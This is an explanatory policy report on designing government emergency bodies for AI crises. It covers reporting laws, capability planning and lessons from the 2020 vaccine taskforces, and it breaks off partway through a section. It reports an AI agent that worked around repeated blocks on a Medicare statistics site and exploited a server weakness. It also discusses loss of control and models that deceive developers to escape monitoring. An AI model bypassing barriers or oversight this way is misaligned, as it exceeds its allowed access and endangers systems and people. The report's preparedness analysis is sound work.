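# Designing emergency government bodies for an AI crisis

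## What an emergency body is and why governments want one for AI

An emergency body is a government unit that ministers create or activate to deal with a crisis. It has more freedom to act than an ordinary department, and may hire without the usual competitions, sign contracts within days, or give orders that officials could not normally give. Governments have built such bodies for wars, floods, bank failures and epidemics, and the best-known recent ones bought Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Some governments and policy groups now want one for artificial intelligence. They are worried about AI incidents, in which an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it. Officials may have only hours or days to find out what happened and respond.

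### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 researchers at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, set an AI agent to look into public spending on medicines. An agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task by itself. It searches the web, writes and runs code, and chooses each step based on the results of the last. This one ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. According to a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawn from documents tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

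In the transcript of his *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese explained that the site repeatedly blocked the agent's requests, and the agent tried other routes until one worked. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It used this method to read parts of internal program files and settings, obtain a list of files, and write a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or login details, and Albanese said there was no evidence of harm to any individual.

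The intrusion took place on 18 June (19 June in Australia), according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. OpenAI's security staff had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs. They told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an address for public tip-offs. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone there began to deal with the message. After the weekend, the agency's analysts tested the weakness, confirmed it on 15 September and alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber defence and signals intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI had offered a briefing in that email, but Services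 Australia first asked for details on 22 September.

Up to eight weeks passed before OpenAI noticed, and at least four more before it told anyone in Canberra. The news then took nine days to get from one part of the government to another. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised for both the access and its handling of the response.

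Earlier notice would not have prevented the intrusion, which was over before anyone knew of it. But the weakness was still there when analysts tested it in September, and for twelve weeks a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could have found it too. With a warning in August, Services Australia could have fixed the weakness or taken the site offline. Its staff could have saved the server logs, which many organisations delete after a fixed period, and compared them with OpenAI's record of the agent's steps. Other departments could have searched for the same traces, which mattered because the intrusion may not have been the only one. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported on the day the news broke that three more government systems were potentially compromised. Ministers could also have asked OpenAI to keep the model off the internet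 until the company understood what the model had done.

These steps require a phone number that someone answers at night and a person who knows what to ask, but none of them requires emergency powers.

On 24 September, two weeks after the email, Albanese announced a taskforce to review the affair. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led it. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the taskforce was to determine whether existing laws, roles, escalation routes and information-sharing were fit for an incident involving AI. In November the government accepted all 18 of the taskforce's recommendations, including one to consider compulsory incident reporting. It published them without the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so outsiders cannot check whether the recommendations address the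 problems the taskforce found.

### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its models' earlier training and test runs. According to Bot Mutiny, that review followed another incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

A different sort of incident struck Britain on the night of Thursday 26 November, when the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits, detected an attempt to break into its systems. It took a range of online services down as a precaution (Pylas, 2026, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Four days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the speed and nature of the activity pointed to AI tools, and later in the same answer said he was confirming it.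 His office's written statement that day used only the word "suggested". Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, noted both versions and added that Burnham had not described the attack or said whether AI had helped human hackers or an AI agent had carried it out. The online service for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, came back after six days, but the services for pensions and for personal independence payment, a disability benefit, stayed down (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack*).

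The government describes the DWP attack as misuse, meaning that people used AI to do harm. In a case like this, responders have to find the culprits and repair the damage. If the culprits rent their model from a company, the company can cut off their access, but nobody can do that if they downloaded the model and run it on their own machines.

The Medicare breach was a malfunction, because no one at OpenAI wanted the agent to break into a government server and no one outside the company had taken it over. In a malfunction, the developer is usually best placed to help responders, since it holds the records of what the system did and can switch it off. But it also has the strongest commercial reason to keep quiet, or at least to finish its own inquiry before telling anyone.

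Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it, for instance because it has copied itself onto computers its developer does not run. The Medicare agent worked around barriers, which is one element of loss of control, but nothing made public suggests that OpenAI could not have stopped it had anyone been watching. The British government treats loss of control as a real possibility. Burnham warned in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that AI development might soon involve little or no human input, and that AI could then improve itself in ways nobody could guarantee to control.

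Responders often won't know at first which of these they face. The Medicare intrusion looked like any other hack from the server's side, and a journalist at Albanese's press conference asked whether a foreign state was behind it. An emergency body therefore has to start work before it knows whether to look for a criminal, call a developer or try to contain the AI system.

### The vocabulary of emergency bodies

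People who argue about these bodies often use "taskforce", "agency" and "unit" loosely. The table fixes the terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency body | A government unit that ministers create or activate to deal with a crisis, with more freedom to act than an ordinary department | Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines |
| Ad hoc taskforce | An emergency body that ministers set up after a crisis has begun, for one purpose and a limited time | The UK Vaccine Taskforce of 2020 |
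| Standing body | A permanent unit with staff, budget and powers in place before any crisis | The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) |
| Surge capacity | People, money and equipment that a government does not keep on full-time duty but can call up quickly under arrangements made beforehand | Military reservists, who hold civilian jobs and train for call-up |
| Mission agency | A public agency with one kind of goal and unusual freedom in hiring and funding | DARPA, which funds high-risk research for the US military, or its British counterpart ARIA |
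| Capture | A public body coming to serve a company, an industry or a politician's private interest instead of the public | An official steers a contract to a firm that has promised him a job |
| Catastrophic error | A decision by the emergency body that itself causes large or irreversible harm, or lets such harm happen | Officials shut down a data centre to stop an AI system, and hospitals that depend on it lose their records |

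Surge capacity is extra staff whose deployment was planned before a crisis. During the DWP outage, 600 civil servants moved to the telephone lines, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026). They were surge capacity only if someone had arranged beforehand who would go and what they would do.

### Why ordinary departments are slow

Much of government's slowness is deliberate. Legislatures and finance ministries added most of the delays after something had gone wrong, and each delay still guards against some risk.

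Approval chains are the most familiar source of delay in government. A proposal to spend money or issue an order goes from the official who wrote it to a manager, then to lawyers and finance staff, then to a minister, and for large sums to the finance ministry as well. Each step adds hours or weeks. In Britain, the most senior official in a department is its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends its money. If a minister wants to go ahead with something the accounting officer thinks improper or poor value, the officer can insist on a written direction from the minister. The delay gives someone with no stake in the proposal a chance to see that it is illegal, unaffordable or foolish, and the approvals leave a record of who decided.

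Competitive tendering slows government purchases. A department making a large purchase must normally describe what it needs, advertise the contract, give companies time to bid and score the bids by published criteria. It must then wait before signing so that losing bidders can object. Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, companies in an open competition usually have at least 25 days to bid, and the wait before signing adds eight working days. These rules keep prices down and give companies without government connections the same chance as those with them. The Act allows a department to buy without competition when the need is extremely urgent, which avoids the delay but also removes these protections.

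Hiring rules work in much the same way. The civil service advertises a post, compares candidates on merit and pays on a fixed scale. For sensitive work it also investigates the chosen candidate's background, which can take months. The US Congress passed its basic merit-hiring law, the Pendleton Act, in 1883, after a man shot President James Garfield in the belief that Garfield owed him a government post. The rules still keep ministers from filling offices with allies, and background checks keep out spies. But they put governments at a particular disadvantage in hiring AI experts. The people who best understand the most capable models tend to work for the companies that train them, known as frontier developers, which can pay far more than governments and make an offer within days.

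Responsibility is also divided. In the Medicare case, Services Australia ran the website, the Signals Directorate had the forensic skill, a coordinator oversaw the national response to cyber incidents, the AI Safety Institute knew about AI models, and the federal police would have handled any crime. One reason for this division is that few citizens would want a single office to hold their health records, intercept communications and make arrests. But before one agency can pass a case to another, someone has to decide that it is serious enough to hand over.

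Only some of the delay during the nine days in Canberra was useful. Analysts spent 14 and 15 September confirming the weakness, which was worthwhile because a false alarm sent to the prime minister would also do harm. But the email also sat in an inbox for 36 hours, which protected nobody, and a designer can remove that kind of delay without losing anything.

An emergency body is hard to design because the checks that slow a government down also prevent favouritism and mistakes. Without tendering, the body can buy computing power in an afternoon, but the contract could go to a supplier who knows the minister. Without an approval chain, it can order a shutdown in minutes, but no one is placed to point out that a hospital relies on the same machines. A good design has to provide the same protection in another way, by making the checks before the crisis, running them alongside the work, or making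 them afterwards with real penalties.

### Whether existing bodies would do

Sceptics can fairly ask why AI needs a separate emergency body. Most rich countries already have a cyber security agency and an office for civil emergencies, and both incidents above were, in form, computer break-ins. DWP immediately turned to the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, as Pylas reported. It said it was still making payments as normal, although some claimants reported late or missing money, according to Bureau of AI. Shortly before the attack, the NCSC had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but stressed, as Martin noted, that they exploited no new kinds of weakness and that basic precautions were the answer. On this view, the money should go to repairing old systems. A new body would also add another boundary for information to cross, and such boundaries were part of the reason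 for the nine-day delay in Canberra.

The Future Society, a non-profit group that works on AI policy, takes the opposite view. It argues that governments have rehearsed plans for cyberattacks and have verification and coordination arrangements for nuclear threats, but have almost nothing of the kind for AI. California, New York and the EU require developers to report incidents, yet no US federal plan governs what happens once a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, and no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. The group helps governments prepare for AI emergencies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about the chips is harder to dismiss. A cyber agency's expertise is in the network under attack. In a malfunction or a loss of control, responders may need to know what a model is doing on its developer's computers,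 which takes different skills and a right of access that a cyber agency may not have.

A surge of incidents could also strain the existing arrangements, since an agency that can handle one incident like the DWP's might not be able to handle ten in a week. According to Pylas, Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, expects AI-enabled attacks on critical British infrastructure by 2028, with attackers finding long-tolerated flaws on a once unimaginable scale.

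The evidence from 2026 favours the sceptics when AI is misused for hacking, where governments need faster contact and more staff inside existing agencies. The Medicare breach supports only a slightly larger change, a duty desk with people who understand AI models and a direct line to every frontier developer. The argument for a separate body with its own powers rests mainly on loss of control and on misuse outside computing, such as help with making a biological weapon. Neither the Medicare breach nor the DWP attack tested how a government would handle those threats.

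## Working out what the body must do, and how fast

Planners have no real loss of control or AI-assisted biological attack to learn from, so they have to work from imagined crises. They usually rank risks by how likely and how harmful each seems, then prepare for the ones at the top. Britain ranked an influenza pandemic at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as Covid-19.

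Capability-based planning lets governments prepare for crises without predicting which ones will happen. Planners collect a wide range of scenarios, work out what the government would have to be able to do in each, and give priority to abilities that help in many of them. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would need to stop the model, even though nobody knows how likely the scenario is. Defence planners have worked this way for two decades. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to AI and tries it on a small scale.

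### From scenarios to capabilities

The method starts with four classes of threat: loss of control, AI-assisted biological attack, AI-assisted cyberattack, and the use of AI by a small group to concentrate power. If planners filled each class with whatever scenarios came to mind, the result would reflect the worries of the moment. Twelve of the 15 national planning scenarios that US officials drew up in the 2000s concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities derived from them.

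Mengesha and colleagues instead describe each class by three yes/no dimensions and look for a scenario that fits each combination. This gives eight combinations per class, or 32 in all. For cyberattacks, the dimensions are whether someone intends the harm, whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI system acts without human approval. For loss of control, they are whether the system is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. Where several scenarios fitted a combination, the team preferred the more severe. The finished library has 28 scenarios by one count in the paper and 29 by another.

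The next step is to list capabilities, each pairing an action with a target. For example, "contain" paired with "compute" means cutting off the computers a model runs on, while "contain" paired with "deployment" means withdrawing the model from its users. The team listed 65 capabilities. A rater judges one capability and one scenario at a time on five criteria.

| Criterion | What the rater decides | Scale |
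|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government use it in time without specific preparation? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it, for lack of any realistic substitute? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How far would it change the outcome, from not noticeably to altering the course of the crisis? | 1 to 3 |
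| Externalities | How much damage would its use do, from expense and effort alone to harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the risk? | 1 to 3 |

Deployability matters most to someone setting up an emergency body, because a capability rated "no" has to exist before the crisis. The rating depends on timing, so raters divide each scenario into a series of moments and find the earliest one at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know to act, and the action could still reach its target. They then look ahead to the last moment before delay would make the capability less effective or more harmful, and ask whether a government could have improvised it by then. An order to cloud companies might stop an escaped model on the first day but achieve nothing on the fourth, when copies are running elsewhere. If officials would need a week to find out whom to call,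 the capability is rated "no".

Finally, the government chooses a rule for turning ratings into priorities. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for externalities. A "worst-case" rule counts only scenarios that threaten human survival, and only capabilities that are necessary and at least partly effective. Because the method never merges the ratings into a single score, a government that changes its mind about risk can apply a new rule without redoing the ratings.

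### Results of the pilot

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. It did the rating itself, without a panel of outside experts, and calls the numbers illustrative.

Raters generally thought that a government could not improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities in time. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was 38% for biological crises and 36% for cyberattacks, where governments can rely more on existing institutions. The cyber figure fits the sceptics' view that existing agencies can handle most AI-assisted hacking. The biological figure is a bigger problem for supporters of a separate body, because it leaves loss of control as their main argument.

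Loss-of-control scenarios also needed the most capabilities at once, up to 12 of the 13 rated. None of these had a substitute, so one failure could defeat the whole response. If each of 12 capabilities had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). At 99% each, all 12 would work 89% of the time. A government that builds half the list may therefore gain much less than half the protection. But 12 is the highest count for any scenario, and the definition of "necessary" raises it by including capabilities that other indispensable measures depend on. Raters with more experience of running emergencies might also have found substitutes that this team missed.

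Two kinds of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under every rule except one, which counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment met it in 32%, more than any other capability. Coordination helps in nearly every crisis but seldom changes its course, so a body that can only convene meetings will need someone else to contain the model.

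The ratings describe what a crisis would demand of a generic, competent government. They do not show which capabilities any actual government has, which requires a separate audit, or specify what should trigger their use.

### What was missing for loss of control

A year before the pilot, the research organisation RAND had examined what already existed to address the same weakness. Its report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found gaps in detection, escalation and containment.

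Detection depended largely on the developers, who tested their models before release and monitored them afterwards, with little independent checking. Models may behave differently under test than in use, and nobody may be monitoring the models that people download and modify. Experts also disagreed about which capabilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs mattered most. There was no clear threshold for when a detected case called for an emergency response, and companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate one. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls and malware detection remained essential for containment but might not be enough, especially if an AI system had gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed.

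Somani and colleagues recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, that governments consider compulsory reporting and protect whistleblowers, and that developers prepare containment measures and rehearse their escalation procedures. Most of this would require developers and governments to reach agreements with each other in advance. Exercises in which officials and experts in Europe played out imaginary AI crises showed the need for this. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants who had no agreed triggers spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

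Others have since proposed thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warnings on a numbered scale. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems already in use, or several research findings that support the same conclusion. At level 3 the incidents form a consistent pattern, and at level 4 they are widespread, with signs of deliberate concealment and measurable harm. By level 5, corrective measures no longer work. Because level 4 already involves harm, a designer would want at least a small team at work by level 3. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers eight criteria for officials to apply in sequence when deciding whether to involve other countries, and tries them out on real incidents.

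### An incident regime in three phases

With warning levels alone, a developer's night staff must still judge whether a strange event is serious. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers do most of that assessment before release. Ortega, who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, borrows from the American rules for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research.

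In the preparatory phase, a developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that a model poses no unacceptable danger. One claim might be that the model cannot help a programmer without security training to attack an electricity substation. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case. If someone is found using the model for such an attack, staff can report it without first estimating how much damage might follow. The definition also covers near misses, as nuclear rules do. In 2024 an American nuclear operator had to report that a secondary containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was in danger.

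In the rapid-response phase, the developer has at most 24 hours from discovering an incident to notify a government agency, through a telephone line or mailbox monitored day and night. The agency coordinates containment if the incident requires it. Afterwards, in the phase Ortega calls hardening defences, the agency can investigate the cause, with access to the developer's documents and the model itself, and can require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

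The scheme gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible, because a short case produces few reportable incidents. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on certain broad claims. A larger gap is that the scheme covers only publicly released models. The agent in the Medicare breach ran on an internal model, so its developer would have had no case for the breach to weaken and nothing to report. Developers now use their strongest models internally before release, so such a scheme would have to apply from the first internal use.

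### A time budget

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the handling of a loss-of-control incident into detection, verification, response and recovery. For a government, reporting is a further step after detection, because a developer will usually notice the problem and somebody then has to tell the officials who can respond. It also helps to split the response into deciding what to do and doing it. The time from the start of an incident to effective action is the sum of these stages.

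The hours below are invented for illustration, except that 72 hours is the usual reporting limit in New York's new law.

| Stage | Starting case | Decision time halved | Notification cut to 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: the developer notices | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Notification: the emergency body hears of it | 72 | 72 | 4 |
| Verification: analysts confirm what happened | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Decision: officials choose a response | 12 | 6 | 12 |
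| Execution: staff carry it out | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total hours** | **120** | **114** | **52** |

Halving the decision time saves six hours, or 5% of the 120-hour total. Cutting notification from 72 hours to four saves 68 hours, or 57%. Shorter approval chains and ready-made powers affect only the last three stages, which take 42 hours. Even a body that verified, decided and acted instantly would not stop the incident until hour 78, mostly because notification takes 72 hours.

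The difference matters even more when harm spreads. If the number of compromised computers doubled every 12 hours, a six-hour delay would multiply it by about 1.4, and a 68-hour delay by about 50. Early notice prevents less harm when the intrusion is already over, as it was in the Medicare breach.

Early reports will be less reliable, and some will be false alarms, but there is time to check them. If hasty reports doubled the verification time to 48 hours, the total would still be 76 hours, 44 fewer than in the starting case. A developer can also keep investigating after it reports. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) sketches a schedule that relies on early reporting, as an early proposal for others to criticise. The developer spends the first six hours securing logs and recording which version of the model was running. An independent evaluator checks the developer's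 account during the rest of the first day, officials decide on the second, and public communication becomes the main concern on the third. Officials can keep to this schedule only if they hear of the incident on the first day, whereas a developer that used its full 72 hours would report as the schedule ended.

Past emergencies suggest that governments can act within the shorter budget. Ortega notes that the Soviet authorities evacuated the town nearest Chernobyl 36 hours after the accident began, and that Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. On 11 September 2001 the US Federal Aviation Administration closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. The agency runs American air traffic control, so it did not have to wait for a company to report the problem.

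Once notification takes only four hours, the body's own work accounts for four-fifths of what remains, so speeding up verification and decisions becomes worthwhile. For some incidents, though, 52 hours would be far too long. Gruetzemacher warns that some kinds of loss of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions. For accidental cases, such as many AI agents interacting in a runaway spiral, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic interventions that engineers install beforehand, like the halts that stop trading when share prices collapse. He thinks responding to an AI system that actively resists control needs deliberate, escalating measures, which again require hours of human decision-making.

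### How soon developers must report

Reporting deadlines in new laws differ by a factor of 15. The last column shows the time budget with each normal deadline in place of the 72 hours and the other stages unchanged.

| Law | Who reports | Normal deadline | If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Total hours to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery | 24 hours | 408 |
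| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours from establishing the incident or having reasonable grounds to believe in it | 24 hours | 120 |
| UK, Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not yet law) | Providers of essential, digital and managed services, and data centres | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 for a full report | No separate deadline | 72 |

California's 15-day deadline would be useless to an emergency body, because it would delay action until the 17th day. The law does have a shorter deadline that would work for the most obvious emergencies. The statute, as reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, requires a developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York has the same exception. But the 24 hours start only once the developer recognises the danger, and in a loss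 of control it may not know for days whether lives are at risk. For example, an AI system quietly copying itself between data centres would not obviously threaten anyone's life on the first evening.

New York's Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, makes it harder for a developer to delay reporting by declining to reach a conclusion, because its 72 hours also run from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) adds that the Act covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York, whereas California's law has no such limit.

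The definition of an incident may matter more than the number of hours allowed for reporting it. The amended Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), counts a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only if it results in death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The only near miss it covers is a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An escaped model that had not yet hurt anyone might therefore go unreported, although that is when containment is most likely to work. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified as an incident either.

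The reports also may not reach the people who would respond. New York's reports go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can pass them on to other parts of government but does not have to. Urgent warnings go to whichever police or public safety agency suits the incident. Each transfer lengthens the notification stage, and neither state's law creates a direct channel to a federal emergency body.

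The British bill is stronger on speed and routing. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that a first notice need only identify the organisation, the affected service and the incident, and that both the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre would receive it. The EU already has a similar 24-hour rule. Since 11 September, manufacturers of digital products have had to give early warning of severe security incidents and of weaknesses that attackers are exploiting, according to Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026). The British definition of an incident also includes events that could have done harm but did not. An amendment listed in the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* papers would narrow the definition to events likely to do harm.

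However, the British duty falls on organisations that run regulated services. A hospital supplier or a data centre would have to report a break-in, but a frontier developer would not have to report its own model's behaviour unless it also ran such a service and the incident affected that service. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a government amendment of 19 October that would help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen. The amendment leaves the details to later regulations. The bill returns to the House of Lords on 7 December 2026.

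A designer could combine the British two-step notice with the American focus on developers by asking developers to telephone within about four hours and send a written report later. Other dangerous industries have similar deadlines. American nuclear plants must notify their regulator within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and aircraft operators must report an accident immediately. The caller could briefly state which model is involved, what it appears to have done, whether it is still running, and who at the company can answer questions overnight.

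## What made the vaccine taskforces fast

Developing a vaccine normally takes ten years or more. In 2020 the British and American governments each set up an emergency body to get one sooner, and both countries were vaccinating people against Covid-19 less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Anyone designing an emergency body for AI will want to know how much of that speed came from things another government could copy, such as the bodies' budgets and approval routes, rather than from decades of earlier research or good luck.

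### The UK Vaccine Taskforce

In early 2020 Britain's health department was in charge of vaccines while also dealing with the rest of the pandemic. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser and a former head of research at the drug company GSK, thought vaccines were getting too little attention. A government facing a familiar disease mainly has to buy and distribute an existing vaccine, but for Covid-19 someone also had to get candidate vaccines through trials and find factories to make them.

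*Witness Statement of Alexandra Jones* (Jones, 2025), by the official who set up the taskforce, quotes the message Vallance sent on 24 March to Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser: "It can't all just sit in DHSC [the health department]." Cummings agreed at once. The business department took on the work the next day because it had closer links with industry, and the government announced the taskforce on 17 April.

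At first the taskforce consisted of a few officials who knew little about the drug industry, and a board of outside experts advised them by video call every two weeks. In early May the prime minister asked one of those experts, Catherine Bingham, a venture capitalist who had spent 30 years investing in drug companies, to chair it. *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (Bingham, 2025) lists the conditions she set. She would report directly to the prime minister, work from the business department with a quick route to decisions, have a dedicated budget, serve for six months and approve all communications in advance. The government confirmed her appointment on 16 May, 53 days after Vallance's message. She took no pay, and the government held no open competition for the post, which made the checks on her conflicts of interest especially important.

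Bingham recruited the industry specialists. Nick Elliott, who had a military background and came from the defence ministry, became director general and recruited the officials. He had to deal with the rest of government and make sure everything the taskforce did was legally and procedurally correct. A steering group of 11 people met for two hours on three mornings a week. Each member had one clear task, such as manufacturing, clinical trials or contract negotiations, and could hire the staff to do it. By December the taskforce had the equivalent of about 200 full-time staff, according to *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

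The officials had hired a management consultancy with no specialist knowledge of vaccines to survey the around 190 in development worldwide, but Bingham gave the job to her own experts. They asked whether a candidate could enter human trials in 2020, whether it was likely to work and win approval, and whether its maker could produce it quickly in large quantities. Price was not the main factor. The taskforce first thought it would need up to 12 vaccines, but settled on seven, which used four technologies.

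| Developer | Type of vaccine | Doses (millions) | Binding contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford University and AstraZeneca | Viral vector (a harmless virus carries the genetic instructions) | 100 | August 2020 |
| Valneva | Inactivated whole virus | 60 | September 2020 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA (the genetic instructions travel in a droplet of fat) | 40 | October 2020 |
| Novavax | Protein | 60 | October 2020 |
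| Moderna | mRNA | 7 | November 2020 |
| GSK and Sanofi | Protein | 60 | Not yet signed on 8 December |
| Janssen | Viral vector | 30 | Not yet signed on 8 December |

The five signed contracts covered 267 million doses for £2.9 billion. With the other two, the government expected to pay £3.7 billion for 357 million doses, more than five for every person in the country.

The approval process kept more of the usual checks than the taskforce's reputation suggests. While negotiators worked on a contract, Elliott's staff wrote the business case, which was often more than 100 pages long. It went to the department's accounting officer and then to a panel of four ministers, from the business and health departments, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. Only the ministers could commit the money. They met at short notice, and Bingham, Elliott and the chief negotiator attended to answer questions. The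 taskforce saved time by preparing the documents during negotiations and by putting the ministers most likely to object in one meeting. The business department also received higher spending limits, so its officials could approve smaller sums themselves.

The ring-fenced budget took longer. In June the taskforce asked for £5.2 billion, a figure Bingham admits involved a lot of guesswork. Jones dates the approval to June and July, but Bingham recalls the Treasury endorsing the budget only in September. She says the wait did not delay the work, because her team already had authority to negotiate and needed formal consent only for binding contracts. By November the department expected to spend £6.2 billion.

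The taskforce's quickest decision came in July. Pfizer and BioNTech called to warn that the Trump administration planned to requisition all available doses of their vaccine. Britain had 24 hours to secure a legal claim to its share by agreeing an indemnity, a promise that the government would pay if people sued the companies over side effects. Elliott and the chief negotiator, Madelaine McTernan, got the government to approve the terms in time. Officials had estimated the potential liability over the previous weeks, and Bingham had told ministers they would have to be ready to sign.

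Other plans slipped. An outline agreement in April had aimed for 30 million doses of the Oxford vaccine by September, but by June it was clear that the factories would produce far less than forecast. The summer lockdown then reduced infections so much that the British trial needed longer to show whether the vaccine worked. The British regulator approved the Pfizer vaccine first, on 2 December, and vaccination began on 8 December, earlier than in any other Western country.

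### Operation Warp Speed

The American government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, the day before Bingham's appointment became official. The health and defence departments ran it jointly. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GSK, was its chief adviser, and Gustave Perna, an army general who specialised in logistics, was its chief operating officer. Their target was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office, records that the two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, about two-thirds of it through unusually flexible contracts.

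Warp Speed backed six candidates using three technologies. A candidate needed promising early data and a realistic chance of starting a large trial between July and November 2020. Its maker also had to show it could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. Officials could therefore use the target to reject a vaccine that looked excellent but would arrive in 2022.

Companies normally test a vaccine in sequence. After laboratory and animal work, a phase 1 trial checks its safety in fewer than 100 people, phase 2 tests it in up to a few hundred, and phase 3 in thousands. Because each phase is expensive, companies wait for its results before deciding whether to pay for the next. The Warp Speed companies combined phases or ran them at the same time. Some did animal studies alongside human trials or relied on data from earlier vaccines made with the same technology. All six companies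 still checked safety and antibody responses in a small group before giving the vaccine to thousands of people.

They also started manufacturing during the trials, even though the doses would be thrown away if a vaccine failed. By January 2021 five of the six had begun commercial-scale production, when the US regulator had authorised only two of the vaccines.

The military mostly gave practical help. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, and the programme asked the defence department to lend 16 people as quality inspectors at two plants until the plants could hire their own. One factory was waiting four to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week. To deal with such delays, officials used the Defense Production Act, which lets the federal government put its orders ahead of those from a supplier's other customers. By December they had given priority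 ratings to 18 supply contracts.

The first Americans outside a trial received a vaccine on 14 December, ahead of Warp Speed's January deadline. But by 31 January the companies had released only 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the target of 300 million. Because Warp Speed had set a numerical target, anyone could see how far short it fell.

### Paying before anyone knows what will work

Both programmes relied on at-risk spending, which means paying for production or preparation before knowing whether it will work or be needed. This saves time because manufacturing, trials and purchasing can go ahead at the same time. Funding several candidates makes the buyer less likely to end up with nothing.

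Suppose, for illustration, that each vaccine candidate has a 30% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that seven candidates all fail is 0.7⁷, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%.

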